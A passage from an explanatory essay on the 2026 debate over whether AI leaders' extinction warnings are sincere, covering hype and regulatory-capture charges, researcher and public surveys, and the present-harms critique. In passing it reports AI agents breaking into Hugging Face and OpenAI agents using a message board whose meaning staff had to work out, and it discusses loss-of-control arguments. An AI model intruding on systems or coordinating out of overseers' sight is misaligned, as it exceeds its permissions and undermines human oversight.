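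This is one researcher's experience, but it fits the sceptics of the 2010s fairly well. Their low expectations were also reasonable at first, since AI researchers had failed to deliver on their promises several times. By 2026 the explanation is much weaker, because AI has advanced far beyond what most sceptics expected and LeCun has heard the arguments from Hinton and Bengio for years.

In an August 2023 post on his website, Bengio wrote about how hard it is psychologically for researchers to accept that their own work could lead to catastrophe. He had known the arguments for years but avoided thinking about them, partly because he thought human-level AI was a long way off and partly, he came to suspect, because he wanted to feel good about his work. Psychologists call this second reason *motivated reasoning*, which means accepting arguments more readily when one would like their conclusion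 to be true, and it can affect people who aren't lying and don't own any shares.

Motivated reasoning can just as easily affect people who give warnings. Jordan told Cerf that young researchers who resign in protest know they will attract attention, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and important. Bengio had changed his mind by the time he explained his earlier views, and people tend to judge their old opinions harshly. His account is still valuable because it was embarrassing to give and he had little to gain from it commercially.

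### Who gains from alarm?

Critics who call the warnings hype argue that a company advertises its product by calling it dangerous, because customers will assume that AI capable of ending civilisation can also do routine work such as invoicing. Jordan says Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to attract attention. When Cerf asked whether the Hugging Face incident was "fear marketing" or a sign of something new in the models, Jordan answered "both" but mainly blamed bad engineering. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while it warned of disaster.

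Anthropic's success doesn't show that fear is good marketing, though. Its customers may simply like the product, and Jordan himself says it has found more of a market than OpenAI because it concentrated on writing code.

#### Rules that suit the rule-maker

LeCun has long alleged regulatory capture. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let them control the industry, and Hinton and Bengio of helping people who wanted to ban open research on AI. Karpf claims, more narrowly, that Amodei asks only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

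Amodei's proposals exempt small developers, whereas a firm that wanted to keep out newcomers would probably ask for expensive rules that applied to everybody. But start-ups are not Anthropic's most serious rivals. Jordan expects many businesses to leave Anthropic and OpenAI for open-weight models, most of them Chinese, that they can run themselves. The computing threshold in Amodei's plan could cover the largest of these models, and Anthropic would benefit if the rules kept some of them off the market.

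Karpf is right that Anthropic asks for rules it already follows, but this is weak evidence of regulatory capture. A company that adopted a safety measure because it thought the measure necessary would also want its competitors to adopt it. Support for rules that Anthropic does not yet satisfy would be better evidence of its motives. The speed limits in Amodei's November outline come closest to such rules, because they would restrict whichever company was ahead, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic.

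Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside laboratories. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who can do their job, Karpf says, only because the government requires banks to let them in. Karpf doubts that evaluators could stay independent:

- Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn much less, they will eventually apply to work there.
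- If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, an American energy company, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron and approved accounts that hid its debts, and both firms had collapsed by the end of 2002. This is a strong objection to voluntary arrangements. Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, which would answer part of the objection, but somebody would still have to pay them well.

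#### An excuse for shareholders

Jordan calls the demands for a slowdown "theater". Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and public companies must explain their results to investors every three months. He says a company that missed its targets could tell shareholders it had been busy saving humanity.

It would be odd for a company to prepare this excuse in advance, since investors who believed it would expect lower growth and pay less for the shares. The idea also fits poorly with the charge that the same warnings are hype meant to raise the share price. A company could use the warnings as hype before it sells shares and as an excuse afterwards, but neither company has reached the second stage yet. If one of them misses a target and blames safety, investors can ask which model it delayed and for how long.

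### The comparison with tobacco

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, accuses the AI industry of a more elaborate strategy. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, so that governments would never have enough evidence to act, and other industries copied them.

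Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies instead talk up an enormous future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have made. He traces the motive to the European Union's AI Act, which politicians were still negotiating in 2023. Executives signed a call for a pause that March and then did not pause. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

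Kayser-Bril's case rests mostly on timing and motive. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents, which showed historians that the companies knew more about the danger of smoking than they admitted. Nobody has produced a document in which an AI executive calls the extinction risk a useful fiction. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the story in a secret meeting and suspects they simply noticed how well it worked.

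He also says that American government documents from 2016 didn't list the collapse of society as a risk of AI. But the best-known one, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines might cause human extinction. It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. American officials had therefore considered the idea well before ChatGPT, though Kayser-Bril is right that officials gave it much more attention in 2023.

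If the warnings were meant to protect the companies from the AI Act, they worked badly. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, but the law passed in 2024 included them, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Critics still had good reason to be suspicious of OpenAI. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the law's demands on systems like its own.

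The cigarette companies knew about a danger and played it down, so the comparison with them would fit AI executives who are more frightened than they admit. Coxon accused some AI leaders of this. Huang's demand for scientific proof before governments act on existential risk also sounds somewhat like the cigarette makers' call for more research. The comparison is unfair to him in one important respect, because the cigarette makers were resisting evidence from large studies of people who had already fallen ill, and no such evidence exists about extinction.

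### Does effective altruism drive the alarm?

LeCun also blames effective altruism for much of the fear. People in the movement did fund a good deal of early safety research, and some of them later worked at Anthropic. People whose friends, employer and donors all share a belief have reason to wonder whether they would have reached it on their own.

But effective altruism can't be the source of the whole idea. Turing and Wiener gave their warnings about half a century before the movement existed, and Hinton says he changed his mind after comparing how digital models and brains learn. Even someone who did get the idea from effective altruists may have good reasons for keeping it. Similarly, many sceptics belong to a profession that distrusts outsiders, but that does not show they are wrong.

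### Alexander's three replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He has a side in this debate, since he is close to effective altruism and helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, but his evidence is easy to examine.

#### Experts outside the companies worry just as much

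Alexander cites a survey in which many AI researchers, mostly academics, took the risk of extinction seriously. He then writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked for Google for ten years before he left in 2023. Alexander's own account of Hinton's resignation implies this. Alexander also quotes Bengio as saying he "regretted his life's work". The New York Times reported that Hinton expressed a similar regret, while Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost".

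These mistakes don't weaken the argument much. Hinton no longer had an employer to promote when he gave his warnings, and Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. A plot by AI companies cannot explain why the two men agree with Amodei.

By the same standard, chip sales can't explain every dismissal. Jordan was at a university when he criticised talk of superintelligence, years before the present quarrel. Pinker is a psychologist, and Gebru is a critic of the laboratories. Each view has independent supporters, so business interests alone can't explain either.

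#### The leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies

In Amodei's case, Alexander points to a 62-page record of a discussion Amodei had on 27 October 2013 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to campaign about the dangers of superintelligence, and several others. Amodei was then at Stanford and had no job in the technology industry. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The group discussed the strategy of Yudkowsky's research institute, so the record shows that Amodei took the subject seriously, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was. It also gives LeCun some support, because one of the others present was Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism who now works at Anthropic.

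Alexander's next document is a podcast interview from July 2017. Amodei said he worked mainly on safety, and he feared an "arms race" in which competing companies would neglect it. He hoped they could learn to cooperate. By then he worked at OpenAI, so he did have a stake in an AI company. The passages Alexander quotes do not mention extinction, so "the exact same warnings" is an exaggeration. But Amodei's hope that competitors would cooperate on safety is very close to the second step of his 2026 plan, and he expressed it four years before he had a company that could profit from it.

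The New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, reports another episode from 2017. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on ethics. Hedley proposed avoiding a "catastrophic" race by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. He recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This account relies on one man's memory of an old argument, and Amodei had hired him. If it is accurate, Amodei and Brockman, who later donated to opposing political networks, were already on opposite sides by then.

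Altman also passes this test, since he warned about superintelligence in 2015, about ten months before OpenAI launched. The test can't be applied to Huang, because he has run Nvidia since 1993 and any opinion he has about modern AI must have come after his stake in computer chips.

#### The plots would be foolish

Alexander's remaining reply is that these plots, if they were real, "would be incredibly dumb". That argument has considerable merit in 2026. The warnings have brought the laboratories the president's scorn and calls for tighter control of their products, and a company can impress customers by publishing test results without warning them that AI might kill them. Most of the largest technology companies never tried the supposed strategy. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that fear of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Nadella said in 2023 that he wasn't worried about human-level AI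 arriving soon.

The reply is weaker for 2023, when senators listened politely to Altman's idea of a licensing agency and heads of government wanted to meet him. Asking for regulation may have looked clever then, and companies do sometimes adopt bad plans.

### Sincere and convenient

If all three replies succeeded, they would show that Amodei and others mean what they say. Karpf already accepts this about Amodei, though not about Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares. Legum finds Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing its own development.

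A sincere belief can lead to this result through a chain of reasoning like the following:

1. Powerful AI could be catastrophic.
2. Somebody will build it soon whatever any one company does.
3. The world will be safer if a careful company builds it first.
4. This company is more careful than its rivals.
5. It therefore has to stay ahead, which takes customers, investors and ever stronger models.

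None of these steps is absurd, but acting on the conclusion means doing exactly what a company interested only in profit would do, so everyone at an AI company has a reason to find the argument convincing. Motivated reasoning is most likely in step 4. Several laboratories each believe they are more careful than the others, and they can't all be right. Step 2 also becomes truer each time another company acts on it.

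Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the danger seriously but criticizes this reasoning (Vitalik (2026), *Contra Scott on SURA*). He discusses a plan that Alexander wants to keep open, in which the "good" companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Alexander prefers this to having worried employees resign at once and alert the public. Buterin writes that the plan differs completely in tone from an openly nationalistic call to race for dominance, but that the two are nearly the same in practice, because under both, "the good guys" accelerate before the bad guys catch up.

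Buterin's objection would apply even if everyone at Anthropic were honest, so evidence of their sincerity can't refute it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

What people said before they had a stake helps distinguish conviction from salesmanship. By this test, Amodei's warnings and Jordan's skepticism both look fairly sincere. But their earlier statements can't show whether later success has affected how they act on their beliefs.

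Financial sacrifices are harder to fake. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI soon dropped the threat to take them. Alexander says that Coxon probably gave up millions by resigning, while Jordan says that people like Coxon already have their stock options. Both could be partly right, because employees who leave usually keep the shares they have earned so far and lose the rest. Outsiders can't tell how much Coxon gave up without knowing how many of his shares he had already earned and how many he had not.

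OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic gave up less by deciding to admit evaluators. Postponing a share sale or holding back a finished model for a year would be much stronger evidence that fear outweighs ambition at either company.

People who have left can speak more freely, and Hinton, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon all kept warning about the danger after leaving their companies. They are not a random sample, since people who leave for a better salary or a quieter life rarely publish a statement about extinction. A survey of everyone who left a laboratory in a given year would be more informative. LeCun dismissed the danger while he worked for Meta and has continued to do so since leaving, so Meta's money alone doesn't explain his opinion, though he still has an AI company to run.

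Lobbying can reveal a gap between what a company says and what it wants. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety precautions for the most powerful models. Meta's opposition matched its public position. Opposing the bill was more awkward for OpenAI and Google, since Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, which is milder support than Anthropic's warnings might suggest. Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his own company.

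Consistent lobbying doesn't prove good faith, however. Andreessen's donations match his manifesto, but they also protect his firm's investments. Anthropic's donations to Public First fit both its stated fears and, if Karpf is right, its business interests. Those fears and interests would conflict over a law that slowed Anthropic more than its competitors, but Congress has not yet passed or rejected one.

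## What do AI researchers and the public believe?

A few famous people dominate the public debate about AI risk, and they may not be typical of their profession. Surveys reach thousands of researchers, but the best-known results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, more than half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, which asked researchers what worried them most, about 3% named existential risk.

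### How likely researchers think extinction is

More than half of the AI researchers who took part in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on 7 November. This majority combines people who want to slow development with people who want to stop it, and the two groups disagree. Amodei, for example, wants development to slow down but thinks stopping it would be a mistake. A researcher could also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, without expecting anybody to lose control of AI.

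The longest-running series of surveys on the danger itself comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. The latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in 2026, but the respondents answered in 2024. Alexander reports that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He expects that the numbers would be higher now, which is a reasonable guess because the respondents answered long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

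AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. People still most often quote a figure from the 2023 survey, a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, notes that the mean was much higher, at 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, while the mean can be pulled up by a few very high answers. If ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean about 16%. It is therefore misleading to say that AI researchers think the chance is 5%, because many of them think it is far lower or far higher.

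According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of respondents in 2023 gave 10% or more, depending on the question. The 2024 figure of "over half" therefore looks like a rise, though possibly a small one. The median for an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023, even though AI had improved enormously.

Many respondents were optimistic about AI but still saw some risk of disaster. In 2023, 68% thought that AI able to do everything people can do was more likely to turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

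### Does the 3% contradict this?

A team at University College London (UCL), led by Cian O'Donovan, asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, a result that *Nature* covered in April 2026. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers, "Our survey suggests not."

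This conclusion goes too far, because the same people could produce both results. Suppose 100 researchers answer both surveys, and 52 of them give extinction a 10% chance. Of those 52, three name extinction as their greatest worry, and the other 49 name things they consider almost certain, such as criminals using AI for fraud. A newspaper could truthfully report either that 3% put extinction first or that 52% see a 10% chance of it. Similarly, homeowners insure against fire but worry mostly about the mortgage.

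The word "worry" also leaves people to decide what counts. One researcher may name the most probable harm, another the worst, and a third one that was recently in the news. Because the question was open-ended, the answers show what came to mind first, but not how seriously people took the dangers they left out. They are good evidence that extinction is not foremost in most researchers' minds, but almost no evidence of how many think the danger is real.

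The 2023 AI Impacts survey supports this reading, because it asked the same people about both kinds of danger. Their median estimate for the chance of extinction was 5%. The survey also asked how much concern eleven harmful scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. At least a third of respondents said the same about each of the other scenarios.

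O'Donovan's team had expected researchers and the public to hold very different opinions about AI. The two groups did differ about its benefits, but they assessed and ranked its risks similarly.

### Can the surveys be trusted?

#### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and argues that they promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. This framing could easily affect the answers. A researcher who would never have mentioned extinction may feel expected to give a number above zero when asked for its probability, and answer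 5%.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey even mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also tried several wordings, giving each to a random group. These are the results for three of them:

| Probability requested in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 16.2% |
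| People's inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Grace is right that the answers are similar, but the second row is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than AI causing extinction at all. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. Still, the narrower wording doubled the median when it shouldn't have raised it, so the difference between 5% and 10% is too unreliable to support an argument.

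None of these variations tests Dietterich's main complaint, because all of them ask for a probability of extinction or something like it. UCL's open question avoids this problem, but it misses dangers that people take seriously and don't think to mention. A survey could address both objections by asking the open question first and then asking for a probability.

#### Vague outcomes

"Severe disempowerment" could mean machines ruling people by force, or people handing over so many decisions that they can't take them back. The question combines both with extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. Asking about extinction separately would solve this.

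A respondent who isn't used to thinking in probabilities may write 5% to mean "unlikely" when a considered answer would be 0.01%. Grace lists this among the criticisms of the survey. The difference matters for policy because a government might act on a danger with a 5% chance and ignore one with a 0.01% chance.

#### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the results would exaggerate how worried the profession is. A reader raised this objection in the discussion below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and Paul Christiano asked how large the bias could be if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond.

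Suppose 100 people answer a survey, and 50 of them give extinction a chance of 10% or more. If 30% of worried researchers respond but only 10% of the others do, those 50 represent about 167 people and the other 50 represent 500. Even with a bias this large, the true share of worried researchers would be 167 out of 667, or a quarter, which is half the survey result but not trivial.

Grace thinks the actual bias is much smaller. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part, so respondents did not need a special interest in the danger. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit over the questions about extinction. She concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines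 smarter than people.

Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median was also 5%, so campaigners can't have produced the result. But many of the estimates came from people who had at most discussed the subject a few times. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believe, though much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. Grace herself says the forecasts are rough, and thinks they matter mainly because they refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

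Non-response is a bigger problem for the UCL survey. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people contacted replied, and the UCL team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs a competing survey and has an interest in pointing this out, but anyone who rejects its 5% median because of a 15% response rate has at least as much reason to doubt the UCL survey's 3%.

How respondents are recruited can affect the result far more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put almost the same question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. These people chose to attend an event about AI catastrophe, so they were not a random sample. They also answered more than two years after the researchers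 did, and they selected their answers from ranges.

It isn't obvious whom a better survey should ask, since most machine-learning researchers have never studied AI risk, while specialists may have chosen the field because they were already worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed specialists in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the others responded. Almost all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the group had little commercial interest in the answer but also few members who could see the newest models before release.

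### Why do experts disagree?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found two broad outlooks. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. Yet 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many of the experts did not know basic AI safety vocabulary. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, for example. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, which fits Krueger's experience of colleagues who dismissed arguments they did not know. Field suggests that explaining the concepts clearly would be a good way to start persuading researchers.

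But it is only a correlation, and it could have come about in other ways:

- People who are already worried about AI read more about safety.
- People who think the danger absurd see no reason to learn its terminology.
- Some third factor, such as working on language models instead of factory robots, makes a researcher both more worried and more likely to meet the terms.

Field's survey shows that people can be concerned about AI without knowing the safety vocabulary. In it, 78% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 57% held that view without having heard of the term. Knowing the arguments doesn't always lead to concern either, since LeCun has heard them for years and still rejects them. An experiment could teach the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group, then compare the two halves to test whether learning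 the concepts makes people more concerned.

#### Taking the arguments apart

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what experts say when they have hours to explain themselves. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American programme on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared, and used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises. They distinguished five types:

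- a fact about the present
- a forecast
- a claim about what causes what
- a definition
- a judgment about what is good or bad

The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one such premise.

LeCun forecasts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He claims that the assistant will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. From these and other premises, he concludes that people can manage AI's catastrophic risks. Yampolskiy concludes the opposite. He says that permanently controlling a superintelligence would require extremely complex software to stay free of errors for a hundred years or more, and that there is no second chance with an existential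 risk.

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider extinction debate. The guests seldom disagreed about current facts and differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes.

Among near-term harms, forecasts and causes also mattered most when guests discussed jobs, but much more depended on values and definitions when they discussed artificial companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good people were looking for, a question that more data on loneliness would not settle.

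The extinction debate was also the most divided. When the researchers paired an optimistic conclusion with a pessimistic one, the two contradicted each other in 82% of cases on extinction, 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about jobs can both be right, because AI could create many new occupations and still put truck drivers out of work.

Podcast guests are an unusual group, and their public arguments may not be their real reasons. Language models did most of the analysis, although two people checked a sample from thirty speakers. But if the general finding is right, people who dismiss the danger don't usually care less about human survival than people who are worried. Evidence could then change at least some of their minds, which would be much harder if the disagreement came from different values.

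Some of that evidence already exists, because past forecasts about AI can now be checked. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results weaken any dismissal of safety concerns that relied on slow progress. They don't show who is right about control, since someone can correctly predict how capable a model will be and still be wrong about whether people can stop it.

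### What the public thinks

Americans sound more alarmed than AI researchers do. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That includes 17% who called this outcome "almost certain", 20% who called the risk "significant" and 26% who called it moderate. The London firm Public First began polling five days after Coxon resigned, so some of the alarm may have been a reaction to the resignation.

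In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% already said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). The share who fear destruction was higher in the later poll, at 63%, but the two polls can't show whether opinion changed because they used different scales. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call it a "moderate risk" but would be wrong to call it "somewhat likely".

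People can believe this and carry on using AI without contradicting themselves, though SmarterArticles finds it strange. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person who stops asking a chatbot to draft emails loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

Trump and Harris voters differed less than Trump's "hoax" post might suggest. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. About half of all respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

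#### Slowing, pausing and stopping

What people say they want done about AI depends partly on the choices a pollster offers. In *Politico*'s poll, which offered two, 48% said AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people who chose a pause in the first poll might well have chosen a milder option if the poll had offered one.

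In the most recent of these polls, from October 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults about the speed of AI development without proposing a remedy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The majority probably includes many people who have never thought about extinction, since someone can think AI is developing too fast because of its effect on schools or jobs.

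#### Jobs or extinction?

The AP-NORC poll comes closest to comparing near-term harms with long-term risks. It asked how important various aims should be to the US government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental damage as highly important. Only about half rated technological innovation that way, and slightly fewer did for competing with China, which is Trump's reason for not slowing AI development.

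People could call every aim very important, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they had to. Many of them would probably put jobs well ahead of extinction if asked an open question. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He could still want the government to keep AI under human control, just as a researcher can name misuse as the first concern and also give extinction a 10% chance.

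## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from damage AI is already doing. Ministers, journalists and donors have limited time and money, and whatever they spend on a hypothetical superintelligence can't help someone whom software has wrongly rejected for a job. The surveys of researchers and the public show that one person can easily worry about both, but any hearing time a parliamentary committee gives to one is unavailable for the other.

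### What the critics say

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published a letter calling for a pause. Four researchers responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named three: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them.

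They also objected that such language hides who is responsible. If a chatbot sounds like a mind with its own purposes, people may blame it for what it produces, whereas "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products. They wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls, to have a say.

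The four slightly overstated their case. The pause letter did ask whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and it called for liability when AI causes harm. But its main proposal, a pause in training more powerful models, would have done nothing about the models already in use.

#### Three harms and their scale

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's research institute, DAIR, list present harms from AI, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in health care and deepfake pornography.

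In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because face recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a blurry picture of a shoplifter. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. Nobody knows the true number, because police often don't disclose that they used the software.

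The health care example affected far more people. American hospitals used software to choose which patients should get extra care, and in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that one widely used program was biased against Black patients. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, health systems applied similar software to about 200 million Americans a year.

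Among AI's present harms, deepfake pornography is growing fastest. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, made about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

#### From harms to distraction

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres go further. They trace the ambition to build general AI back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that the movement's heirs use words such as "safety" to evade accountability. Even if their history is right, it doesn't show whether talking about extinction takes anything away from work on present harms. Their claim about accountability is easier to check, because it implies that companies that talk about safety face fewer penalties for other harms.

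In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in choosing what to pay attention to. Rules written for a rogue superintelligence may also conflict with other aims. For example, a ban on publishing models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make AI harder for outsiders to examine and could help a few companies form a monopoly.

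They claim that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone can't explain this difference, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control. They also need to claim that work on present problems reduces the risk of extinction. Some of it does, such as work on detecting manipulation, but OpenAI's staff would not have learned what its agents' message board meant by auditing hiring software.

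Richards and colleagues would let research on existential risk continue, and object only to making it a global priority. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.

In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also take long-term risks seriously, but they object to how longtermists compare them with present harms. If a small chance of extinction is multiplied by the number of people who might ever live, it automatically outweighs any present harm, so "one framework is designed to override the other". This describes strict longtermism fairly but fits Coxon and Hubinger much less well, because they think that within about ten years AI might kill people who are alive now.

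The complaint resurfaced in September 2026, when the heads of several laboratories called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the executives' sincerity makes no difference, because talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing harms that people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines at the time. In the same week, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse.

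Lennard's examples also count against her argument. The public had heard warnings of extinction for more than three years by then, and the movement against data centres had grown anyway.

### The argument in steps

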